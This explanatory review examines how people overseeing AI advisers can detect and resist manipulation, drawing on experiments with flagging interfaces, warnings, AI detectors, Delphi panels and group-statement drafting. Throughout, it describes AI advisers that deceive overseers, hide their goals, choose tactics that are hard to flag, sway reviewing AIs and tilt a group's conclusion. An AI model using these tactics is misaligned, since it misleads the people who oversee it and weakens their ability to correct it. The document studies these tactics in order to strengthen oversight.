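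| Checks facts | False claims, such as a test that never took place | Confidence in a report that is accurate but leaves something out |
| Summarises or rewrites | Flattery, repetition and sheer volume | A missing caveat, or a mistake of the reviewer's own |
| Decides what to pass on | Anything the reviewer recognises as misleading | Gaps that the manager has no way of noticing |

The manager depends least on a reviewer who only adds flags to the AI's report, because she still sees the original. If the reviewer rewrites the report, the manager may lose evidence about the AI as well as its rhetoric. An AI that dodged the same question three times would look suspicious in the full thread, but the reviewer might summarize this as "the AI didn't specify which currencies it tested".

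AI summaries also tend to make findings sound more general than they are. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI-written summaries with the scientific texts they came from. They also compared AI summaries directly with summaries written by people, and the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the AI summaries. A summary could easily turn "refunds in pounds passed every test" into "refunds passed every test". A reviewer who summarises should link each sentence to the passage it came from.

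### An interface that exposes manipulation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues tested their interface, DISARM, in an experiment with 488 people in the United States. Each person asked an AI for advice on a subject they felt unsure about, sending it between seven and ten messages. The AI secretly tried to steer them towards a harmful belief, for example by nudging someone who had asked about managing money towards high-risk choices. The researchers randomly assigned 238 people to use DISARM and 250 to use an ordinary chat window.

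After the AI's third reply, DISARM users saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a small tag under any reply that contained a manipulative tactic showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Users could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and its hidden aim. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

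On a scale from 0 to 100, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's goal in the ordinary chat and 3.3 points with DISARM, which is 78% less. Their confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups, so the flags didn't make users less confident.

DISARM changed what people thought of the AI more than what they planned to do. Their trust in its intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of how ethical it was fell by 0.85 standard deviations, while their willingness to act on its advice fell by 0.52. Smith and colleagues only asked people what they intended to do and didn't observe any real decisions.

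Even with the flags in view, users offered no resistance to the AI in 40.5% of their 1,927 messages. They argued with what it had said in 28.4% and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. Users who resisted less moved further towards the AI's goal, though they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

The result is hard to apply to oversight because DISARM didn't have to detect any tactics. The AI planned its tactics before each reply, and the interface took its labels from that plan. When the researchers had an AI classifier label the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with their own labels barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two researchers who did the labelling agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49.

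The experiment also had no honest adviser for comparison, so it can't show whether DISARM users became better at telling good advice from bad or just less willing to accept any advice.

### Which warnings work?

DISARM combined detailed flags with a general notice, so it isn't clear how much the flags contributed. Two other experiments from 2026 tested simple warnings, with different results.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat about a policy with an AI that tried to persuade them using facts and evidence. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the group that got no warning and by 13.1 points in the group that saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label along with the AI's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and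 the order to conceal its goal.

The plain label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, at least 98% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. People who had read the instructions argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative.

A warning about flattery was less successful. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with an AI that always took their side. Some saw a banner saying that the AI "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The banner slightly lowered their trust in the AI, but they were about as convinced that they had been in the right as those who didn't see it, and no more willing to make amends. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit.

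The difference may be that the successful warnings specified what the AI was trying to make people believe. A banner about what an AI "may" do leaves users to work out whether it is doing so now. But people may also find it harder to discount praise for their own behaviour than arguments about a policy, and these experiments can't separate the two explanations.

A company could easily show the manager the instructions it has given the AI. If they include "help the team meet Friday's release date", she should know that before she reads the report. But if the AI had developed an aim that nobody gave it, the instructions would not include that aim.

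A warning also seems to work better before people have made a choice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes shopping experiments with 2,012 people, in which chatbots steered some of them towards sponsored books. The vast majority still kept their book after learning what the chatbot had been doing. The revelation lowered the share by only about five percentage points. In the DISARM experiment, people who had seen flags during the chat rated the advice lower than the others did, even after everyone had learned the AI's true aim. The senior engineer's comments will therefore probably help the manager more if they arrive with the report than the next day.

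### How well can AI detect manipulation?

If a reviewer can't see the adviser's plan, it has to recognise manipulation from the conversation. Experiments in 2025 found that AI systems could often detect that something was wrong but were poor at identifying the problem.

*ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) tested this on simulated conversations, most of them written by AI models instructed to use a particular tactic for at least ten turns. The best detector, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.91 for spotting manipulation of any kind. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases a detector finds with the share of its flags that are right. But so many of the conversations were manipulative that flagging all of them would have scored at least 0.80.

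Across all categories, including specific tactics, Gemini scored 0.62. It found 91% of the conversations that exaggerated a fear, but fewer than half of its flags for that tactic were correct. An overseer would particularly want to know about gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely more on the manipulator, but Gemini found only 57% of cases. Contro and colleagues conclude that such detectors aren't yet reliable enough for real oversight.

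Manipulation is even harder to detect in conversations among several people. For *SELF-PERCEPT*, Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) collected 220 such conversations from transcripts of the reality show *Survivor*, whose contestants scheme to vote each other out. OpenAI's GPT-4o was at best 42% accurate at identifying which of 11 tactics the contestants used. The five students whose labels served as the correct answers agreed only moderately with one another. So part of the problem is that people don't share a clear standard an AI could learn.

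A reviewer may also notice manipulation without reporting it. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, asked AI models whether an assistant was manipulating a simulated user. The models almost never accused an honest assistant but missed 73% of the malicious ones. When the researchers instead asked for a score from 0 to 10 and treated even low scores as suspicious, the models missed only 20%. The models had evidently picked up some signs of manipulation but set too high a threshold for saying yes. A manager who uses an AI reviewer should therefore ask for a score rather than a yes-or-no answer, although a lower threshold usually causes more false alarms.

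Those conversations were very short, with at most one extra turn. Even so, assistants that planned their strategy in advance got lower manipulation scores and met less resistance from simulated users than those that didn't.

The largest test so far, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers single replies from 15 AI models acting as company assistants, 619,600 in all. In one example, a customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. Without a sales goal, the assistant always recommends the refund. When the company has told it to promote the voucher, it cites the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

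The researchers tested whether detectors could distinguish replies that exploit something the customer has disclosed from ordinary sales talk. Two commercial models without special training, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, were right about 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Both are small, fast versions, and stronger ones might do better. Much smaller models that the researchers trained for the task reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% when they could also read the customer's message. If errors are equally common in both directions, 62% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6 and 83% to about 1.9.

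Even 83% accuracy would cause problems in practice if manipulation were rare. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, ten of them manipulative. A detector that correctly classifies 83% of both the manipulative and the harmless recommendations would flag about eight of the ten, along with 168 harmless ones. Only about one flag in twenty would be correct, and the manager would soon stop reading the flags.

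Among the vulnerabilities tested, the best trained detector had the most trouble when the customer had written "I don't really understand how these things work," which is where an overseer might need it most. It was also less accurate on kinds of vulnerability left out of its training. Telling whether a push came from a hidden goal was even harder. When the company had told the assistant to look neutral, detectors trained only on openly stated goals did little better than guess. Adding examples of hidden goals to their training helped considerably.

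The number of flags in a report is not a good measure of its danger. Jiang and colleagues note that in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, how often a model tried to manipulate people didn't reliably predict how well it succeeded, so a report with one flagged passage could mislead the manager more than a report with ten.

Capable models may also favour tactics that are hard to flag. In the 13,000 simulated conversations in *CogManip*, no model flatly denied a fact. The models relied more on flattery, vagueness and reframing. The judge that scored the conversations could read each model's reasoning, which an outside reviewer may not be able to see.

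### When the reviewer is wrong in the same way

A reviewing AI may miss the same faults the adviser missed. Suppose the adviser overlooks one serious fault in ten. If the reviewer also overlooks one in ten, and its mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's, only one fault in a hundred gets past both. But if the reviewer overlooks half of the faults the adviser missed, five in a hundred get past both.

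An AI reviewer is likely to share some mistakes with the AI it reviews. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of many language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Using a reviewer from a different company is still sensible, but it doesn't guarantee an independent judgment.

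AI critics can still be useful. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested one that looked for bugs in AI-written code. On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to those by paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also invented bugs, but people working with it reported fewer invented bugs than it did alone, and caught about as many real ones. This suggests giving the AI's critique to the senior engineer, who can discard the invented problems, rather than directly to the manager. But the model that wrote the code in that test wasn't trying to hide its mistakes.

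The adviser might also persuade the reviewer. In *CogManip*, GPT-4o played the human user and was less likely to keep to its own judgement in conversations with more manipulation (a correlation of −0.89). GPT-4o also did the scoring, so some of the correlation may reflect expectation bias in the scoring. In simulations by Pi and colleagues, AI users accepted a malicious assistant's recommendation in 15% of cases without an extra turn and 36% with one.

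However, the reviewer doesn't have to talk to the adviser. It could examine the code and the test log without seeing the adviser's report, list the problems it finds, and only then compare its list with the report. An adviser can't use a clever explanation to sway a reviewer that has already recorded its conclusions, but the adviser could still hide a fault in the code.

### Why panel members should judge alone first

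People who know the payment system may have different blind spots from an AI and from each other. Suppose five engineers each have a 60% chance of correctly judging whether the refund change is safe. If they judge independently and the majority decides, the panel will be right 68% of the time. If four of them agree with whoever speaks first, it will be right 60% of the time, the same as one engineer alone. It will also be unanimous, so the manager will probably trust it more.

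The same problem affects numerical estimates, such as how many refunds will fail. If the errors of n people have a correlation of ρ, and all are equally accurate, their average is only as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

people whose errors are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, five people are worth 1.7 independent ones, and even a hundred are worth slightly less than two.

Panelists' errors can be correlated even if they have never spoken to each other. If all five engineers read the AI's report first, an omission in it could mislead all of them. At least some should start with the code and the test log.

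Discussion can make the problem worse because people who speak early and confidently have too much influence. In 2009, Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff published a study of strangers who solved mathematical problems in small groups. For 94% of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anybody suggested. Members with dominant personalities seemed more competent to the others, largely because they offered more suggestions, but they weren't better at the task. An AI that takes part in a meeting could always speak first and would sound well informed.

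People who already agree also tend to become more extreme when they talk, which psychologists call group polarisation. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions with others from their own city. Afterwards, the Boulder residents were more liberal and the Colorado Springs residents more conservative, even when they gave their opinions privately. Opinions within each group also became more alike. Two likely reasons are that members mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, and that they want to fit in. If five developers all eager to release the refund change discuss it for an hour, they may come out more confident without having learned anything about its safety.

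### The Delphi method

The Delphi method tries to keep the useful part of a discussion, the exchange of reasons, without the social pressure. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s to collect forecasts from experts. A typical exercise has four steps:

1. A coordinator sends every member the same question. Each writes an estimate and the reasons for it, without seeing the others' answers.
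2. The coordinator sends back a summary, which usually gives the middle estimate, the spread and the main reasons, but no names.
3. Each member reads the summary and either revises the estimate or explains why it should stand.
4. The coordinator repeats this until the answers stop changing much, often after two to four rounds. The middle estimate from the last round becomes the group's answer.

Suppose the five engineers estimate the chance that the refund change will pay customers the wrong amount at 2%, 3%, 5%, 5% and 40%. In a meeting, the most junior engineer might keep her 40% to herself after hearing the others. In a Delphi exercise, the others read her reason without knowing who wrote it: the yen has no smaller unit like the penny, but the code seems to divide every amount by 100. They can check this in a few minutes, and if she is right they will raise their estimates.

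Agreement alone doesn't show that a panel is right. In an early RAND exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end, but nobody has been able to check them.

Delphi has done fairly well where researchers have been able to check the answers. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that it was more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. It was also more accurate than averaging people's first estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. In a later experiment by Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong, with 227 people and ten factual questions, Delphi groups were as accurate as face-to-face groups on eight questions and more accurate on two, with no significant difference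 overall.

These comparisons didn't involve an adviser trying to mislead the group. Delphi might be more valuable against such an adviser, because the adviser couldn't address the panel directly or win over its most influential member. But it would depend heavily on the coordinator's honesty, because the coordinator decides which reasons the panel members read.

### When another AI seems convinced

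Companies increasingly use several AI agents together, so a manager might be in a group chat where one agent recommends the release and another changes its mind and agrees. That agreement can look like independent support.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) tested a situation like this with 480 people in Japan. An AI tried to persuade them to eat more regular or balanced meals. In three of the four groups, a second AI called Yuu joined as a fellow listener and was sceptical at first. Yuu accepted the advice on the third turn in two of those groups and never accepted it in the other.

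People found the persuader more convincing when Yuu accepted the advice than when it didn't, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Their own acceptance of the advice also jumped on the turn when Yuu accepted it. But they did not find the persuader significantly more convincing when Yuu was persuaded than when there was no companion.

Compared with having no companion, the clearest effect came from the Yuu that stayed sceptical, which reduced the change in people's attitudes to their eating habits by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. When Yuu came to agree, attitudes changed more if it had first chatted with the person about everyday matters such as sleep or exercise. Similarly, a friendly phone call can build trust that carries over into a negotiation.

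A persistent sceptic might therefore do more to protect an overseer than a convert would do to mislead her. But the advice in this experiment was to eat properly, so the sceptic talked people out of something that would probably have done them good. In a group chat about the refund change, the manager should ask what the sceptic has found rather than count how many agents agree.

### Who writes the group's conclusion?

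Someone has to turn a panel's answers into a conclusion, and an AI can do this quickly. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described tests of a system called the Habermas Machine with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups each wrote their opinion on a political question. The AI drafted several group statements and predicted which the members would like best. The members then ranked drafts and criticised the leading one, and the AI revised it.

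Participants preferred the AI's statements to human mediators' statements 56% of the time, and their views were closer together afterwards. The procedure has some of Delphi's strengths, because members write their opinions separately and no one can dominate the conversation. But the system doesn't check facts, so if all five engineers repeated a false claim from the adviser's report, the statement would probably include it.

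The system was also designed to find wording that members would approve of. Because people will approve of quite different statements, a drafter with an aim of its own could choose the one that suits it. Suppose two engineers favour the release, two want a test in foreign currencies first, and one is undecided. The AI could write "We support the release and recommend further currency testing" or "We recommend currency testing before any release." The group might accept either, but only the second would stop tonight's release.

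Experiments with individual writers suggest that people may not notice such a tilt. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues had 2,582 people write about social issues, some of them with an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences. When the suggestions favoured one side, the writers' attitudes moved towards it, and most didn't realise the AI was biased. Warning them about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards didn't reduce the effect. Reading and approving a group statement is a different task from writing with an AI's help, so this is only indirect evidence about panels.

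The manager can limit the drafter's influence by keeping the members' original answers attached to the statement and asking each member whether it reflects what they wrote. For a decision as small as the refund change, she may not need a joint statement, because she can read five short answers herself and is less likely to miss the one about the yen that way.

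## How can formats be compared when the adviser may be honest or dishonest?

A fair comparison has to test every format with both an honest AI and a misleading one. No published experiment appears to have done this for all four formats. The closest experiments suggest that a persuasive AI in a live chat makes people more willing to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. If so, the best format depends on how often the AI misleads and how much harm the resulting mistakes cause.

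Resistance to manipulation is a poor goal on its own, because an overseer who ignores the AI can't be manipulated by it but also gains nothing from it. Experiments on protective measures often don't measure this loss. For example, the experiment on the interface that flagged manipulative tactics had no honest adviser, so it couldn't test whether the interface also led people to reject honest advice.

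### What a format is worth

Suppose three groups of managers judge the same software releases. The first works without an AI and gets 60% of the decisions right. The second chats with an honest AI and gets 80% right. The third chats with an AI that argues for the wrong decision and gets 35% right. For live chat, the gain from honest advice, G, is then 20 percentage points, and the loss from misleading advice, L, is 25 percentage points.

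If p is the chance that the AI misleads in any one consultation, the value of the format is

(1 − p)G − pkL

The result is in points of accuracy, compared with having no AI. The factor k is the harm from a mistake that a misleading AI causes, divided by the harm from a mistake that an honest AI prevents. If all mistakes are equally harmful, k is 1. k might be 10 if an honest AI mostly keeps the manager from delaying safe releases, while a misleading one gets her to approve releases that pay customers the wrong amount.

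Now suppose that a short written exchange with a night's delay takes accuracy to 74% with the honest AI and 50% with the misleading one, so that G is 14 and L is 10. With these invented numbers, the two formats are worth:

| Chance that the AI misleads | Chat, k = 1 | Writing, k = 1 | Chat, k = 10 | Writing, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.6 | 13.8 | 17.3 | 12.9 |
| 5% | 17.8 | 12.8 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
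| 10% | 15.5 | 11.6 | −7.0 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 6.5 | 6.8 | −61.0 | −20.2 |

Chat gains six points more than writing from an honest AI and loses 15 more to a misleading one. Writing is therefore better when 15pk is greater than 6(1 − p), which means

p > 6 / (6 + 15k)

This threshold is about 29% when k is 1 and about 4% when k is 10. A negative value in the table means the manager would do better without the AI. When k is 10, the value becomes negative once p exceeds 7% in chat and 12% in writing.

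The manager can't know p exactly, but she only needs to know whether it is above or below the threshold. A record of 200 accurate reports, for example, suggests that p is below 1.5% for similar changes. At 1.5%, chat remains better unless k is above 26. A company might therefore use chat for changes to button colours and written consultation for changes to refunds, where a mistake could cost far more.

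Small errors in G and L can change the threshold substantially. If G for writing were 18 instead of 14, the threshold would fall from 29% to 12%. The formula also assumes that p is the same in every format, but an AI might mislead less often in a written thread that other people will read.

### Experiments that measure both gain and loss

The best figures for G and L come from a quiz. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had 888 people answer ten questions, either alone or while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money for succeeding. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

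Quiz takers earned money for right answers and weren't allowed to look anything up. They knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful. A second experiment used the model DeepSeek v3 and some different questions.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | With truthful advice | With deceptive advice | G | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 12.2 | 15.1 |
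| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 8.3 | 17.5 |

Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so people would have done slightly better alone. If all mistakes are equally bad, a chat with Claude is worth having as long as Claude misleads people less than 45% of the time. For DeepSeek, the limit is 32%. If k is 10, the limits fall to 7.5% and 4.5%.

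Claude was better than the paid humans at both helping and misleading people, seemingly because people followed its advice more often, not because they judged it better. They chose the answer Claude argued for 82.4% of the time when it was right and 44.9% when it was wrong. This gives a d′, a measure of how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones, of 1.06. The figure is 1.09 for human persuaders and also 1.06 for people who worked alone, who chose the right answer 70.2% of the time. With DeepSeek, d′ fell from 1.37 to 1.17. These are rough calculations from group averages, but they suggest that chatting made people more willing to agree without improving their judgment.

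A format that only makes an overseer more cautious reduces both G and L, so whether it helps depends on p and k. A format that raises d′ can increase G while reducing L, which makes it better for any p and k. Giving the manager time to read the test logs might do this. The quiz takers couldn't check anything, so the losses in the table are probably larger than they would be for someone who could read the logs.

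Liu and colleagues found that participants became less likely to follow Claude's wrong advice as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their response to its right advice didn't change significantly. Participants also followed Claude much less after confidently rejecting a wrong answer it had argued for. This suggests that people can learn to resist a misleading AI without losing its good advice. But Claude gave them a wrong answer on half the questions, on average, and an overseer whose AI misleads her once in 200 reports would have few chances to learn.

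### Where the gain or the loss is missing

Other experiments have compared honest and misleading advisers without measuring what people would have done alone. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one such trial, of AI advisers on everyday decisions. According to its abstract, people making financial decisions shifted towards harmful options in 35.8% of cases with a neutral adviser and 62.3% with a manipulative one, but the results section gives 28.3% and 61.4%.

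The gap is large either way, but the discrepancy matters for G. The neutral adviser moved people to the best option in 31.7% of cases and to a harmful one in either 28.3% or 35.8%. The lower figure would mean it did slightly more good than harm, and the higher figure would mean it did slightly more harm than good. The comparison is rough because a switch from one harmful option to another may count as a harmful shift. For emotional decisions, the neutral adviser did better, with 28.2% of shifts towards the best option and 12.8% towards harmful ones. G can be close to zero even for a well-meaning adviser, so researchers have to measure it.

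We can't estimate G or L from Google DeepMind's experiments on harmful manipulation either. Akbulut and colleagues gave both versions of their AI a hidden goal, so neither was an honest adviser. The comparison group read one-sided cards instead of deciding alone. The policy questions had no right answers, and the researchers had invented the investment funds and food supplements.

The experiments show that such numbers might carry over poorly from one setting to another. The AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where one version strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Results in India also differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that wants G and L for its own overseers would probably have to measure them on the kind of decision those overseers make.

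### An AI that is wrong by accident

In the quiz, the AI gave wrong advice because the researchers told it to mislead. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) instead studied an AI that gave its own best answer and was right 75% of the time. Participants knew it was usually but not always right. The questions covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, subjects most participants knew little about.

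In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with an older OpenAI model. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. These people followed the model less and did better than the others when it was wrong, but they were not clearly more accurate overall.

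That result shows how average accuracy can understate the value of a protection. The AI was wrong in only a quarter of cases, so a benefit in those cases had little effect on the average. The same protection might be well worth having if accepting a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

In the second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. Research made both groups more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. The extra time therefore didn't protect them, perhaps because they noticed evidence for the AI's answer more readily than evidence against it.

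Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers, and also got 73% right. If they were typical, GPT-4's answers were worth about one point to the people without the list. With an error rate of 25%, this means that

0.75G − 0.25L = 1

so a gain of 10 points from right answers would imply a loss of 26 points from wrong ones. This is only a rough estimate, because the researchers didn't assign those ten people at random, and their scores ranged from 50% to 90%. However, two of them beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. An experiment without an unaided group could easily miss the possibility that the AI is adding nothing.

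### The closest existing comparisons

Khan and colleagues came closest to comparing formats directly. They found that judges who read a finished debate were as accurate as judges who could question the debaters, which is similar to comparing a written report with live chat. But the main experiment collected only 953 judgements. If these were spread evenly over the four versions, each had about 240, which is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points but not six. The experiment also included neither an overnight delay nor a person who reviewed the AI's arguments for the judge.

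Recchia and colleagues used chat in one study and written answers in the other. Final accuracy was 71% with chat and 74% with written answers. This difference can't be attributed to the format, because the study with written answers also had a newer model, more carefully selected participants and internet access.

Other experiments compare variations of a single format. *AI Watchdog* (2026), for example, tested different warnings about manipulative tactics on 150 people, all of whom used live chat.

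### How to test the four formats

A direct test would need participants with expertise, such as engineers who approve software releases. They would judge changes that other engineers had already investigated thoroughly, so the researchers would know which ones were safe. The AI should know more about each change than the participants, as it would in a real consultation.

Each engineer would use only one format, because an engineer misled by the AI in a chat might be more suspicious in the next format. The AI would argue for the right decision in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half, in random order. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) used a similar design for people reporting illegal posts. Some participants had no AI assistance, and the rest received correct help on one post and an error on another. The three kinds of error included a legal rule that almost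 applied and one that was irrelevant. A test of overseers could likewise include subtle and obvious falsehoods.

The misleading AI should sometimes call a faulty change safe and sometimes call a safe change faulty. The two mistakes have different consequences, and a format might protect against one more than the other.

Every group would spend the same total time on each case:

| Group | Use of 40 minutes per case |
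|---|---|
| Asynchronous written exchange | 20 minutes one afternoon and 20 the next morning, with written answers from the AI overnight |
| Live chat | 40 minutes with the test logs and the chat both open |
| Time-limited session | 10 minutes with the AI, then 30 alone with the logs |
| Mediated review | 15 minutes for a colleague to comment on the AI's report, then 25 for the engineer |
| No AI | 40 minutes alone with the logs |

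The AI would also have to use the same content in each format. For every case, the researchers could write ten claims for each side, with supporting evidence, and allow the AI to use only those. They should also keep its tone constant, because part of Claude's advantage over human persuaders in the quiz experiments seemed to come from words such as "absolutely" and "completely". A second round without these restrictions would then show how the formats perform in normal use, when a chat may contain more claims than a short report.

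How many judgements would this take? Suppose the researchers want to distinguish 80% accuracy from 74%, as in the invented example with an honest AI. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each format needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.26) / 0.06² ≈ 770

independent judgements. But judgements by the same person aren't independent. If each engineer judges ten cases with honest advice, and the judgements of one person have a correlation of 0.05, the number rises by 45% to about 1,120, or 112 engineers per format. The same engineers could judge another ten cases with misleading advice to measure L. Comparing all four formats with each other would require still more, because there are six pairs and so more opportunities for a chance result.

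Testing four formats, each with 112 engineers judging 20 cases, would require 8,960 judgements. Recchia and colleagues paid their freelancers $17.50 per question, and each question took about 20 minutes to research. At the same rate, the test would cost more than $300,000, not counting pay for the group without an AI, and engineers would probably charge more. A large AI company could afford this, though it would be expensive for an academic experiment.

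The researchers would also need many different cases, because accuracy in the freelancers' study varied much more between questions than between people. If one format got the easier cases, it could look better than it was. Every case should therefore appear in every format, with honest advice for some engineers and misleading advice for others.

The hardest problem is that real AI systems presumably mislead far less than half the time. An engineer who has caught the AI lying three times in one morning will be more alert than one who trusts it after months of good advice. But if the AI misled in only one case in twenty, the researchers would need about 15,400 judgements per format to get 770 with misleading advice. It would take fewer judgements to give some engineers a long run of honest advice before the first misleading case, and see whether the ranking of the formats changes.

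### When nobody tells the AI to persuade

Most experiments on AI persuasion instruct the AI to persuade, so they may be a poor guide to ordinary consultations. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined what models do without that instruction. They simulated 6,000 conversations in which five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, gave advice or information on subjects such as politics, marketing and mental health. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also labelled the persuasive techniques in all the replies.

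When the AI wasn't told to persuade, 99.96% of its replies still used at least one of 40 persuasion techniques, compared with 63.4% of popular human replies to similar questions on Reddit. Many of these replies may not have been manipulative, because the techniques include encouragement and logical argument. Logical argument appeared in 69% of the AI's replies, and it is what a manager wants when asking why a release is safe. Akbulut and colleagues counted only eight manipulative tactics, which helps explain why they found a much lower rate, 8.8%, when the AI wasn't told to use them.

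Ordering the models to persuade made framing, which means presenting facts in a way that favours one conclusion, more common by 18 percentage points. It also reduced the share of replies that encouraged the user to reflect from about 21% to 4%. Experiments that order an AI to persuade may therefore suppress replies that help people think for themselves, and so overstate the influence of everyday advice.

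The audit can't show whether this happens, because its users were simulated and it measured techniques rather than effects. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen argues that influence also depends on the person, the length of the interaction and the setting, so she considers randomised experiments with people the best way to measure it. The DeepMind experiments support her point. People whose AI appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs in its favour, although these were only correlations.

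The instruction to persuade affects G as well as L. In the quiz, the "honest" AI always argued for the right answer with full confidence. An honest AI in real use is sometimes wrong and should say when it is unsure. Expressing uncertainty could make it less persuasive when it is right, but could also help an overseer decide which claims to check.

An AI ordered to mislead is a more reasonable stand-in for an AI that deliberately misleads its overseer, since both try to get a wrong answer accepted. But an AI with its own aim might mislead only when it expects to succeed, while the AI in the quiz had to argue for whatever answer it was given.

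The test of the four formats should therefore include a third adviser, which gives its own best answer without being told to persuade. The researchers could also vary how strongly an AI pushes without using instructions. Gausen describes a month-long trial with 3,500 people in which her colleagues used steering vectors, which directly adjust a model's internal activity, to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. If the same method worked for persuasion, researchers could increase the pressure step by step and find the level at which each format stops protecting the engineers.
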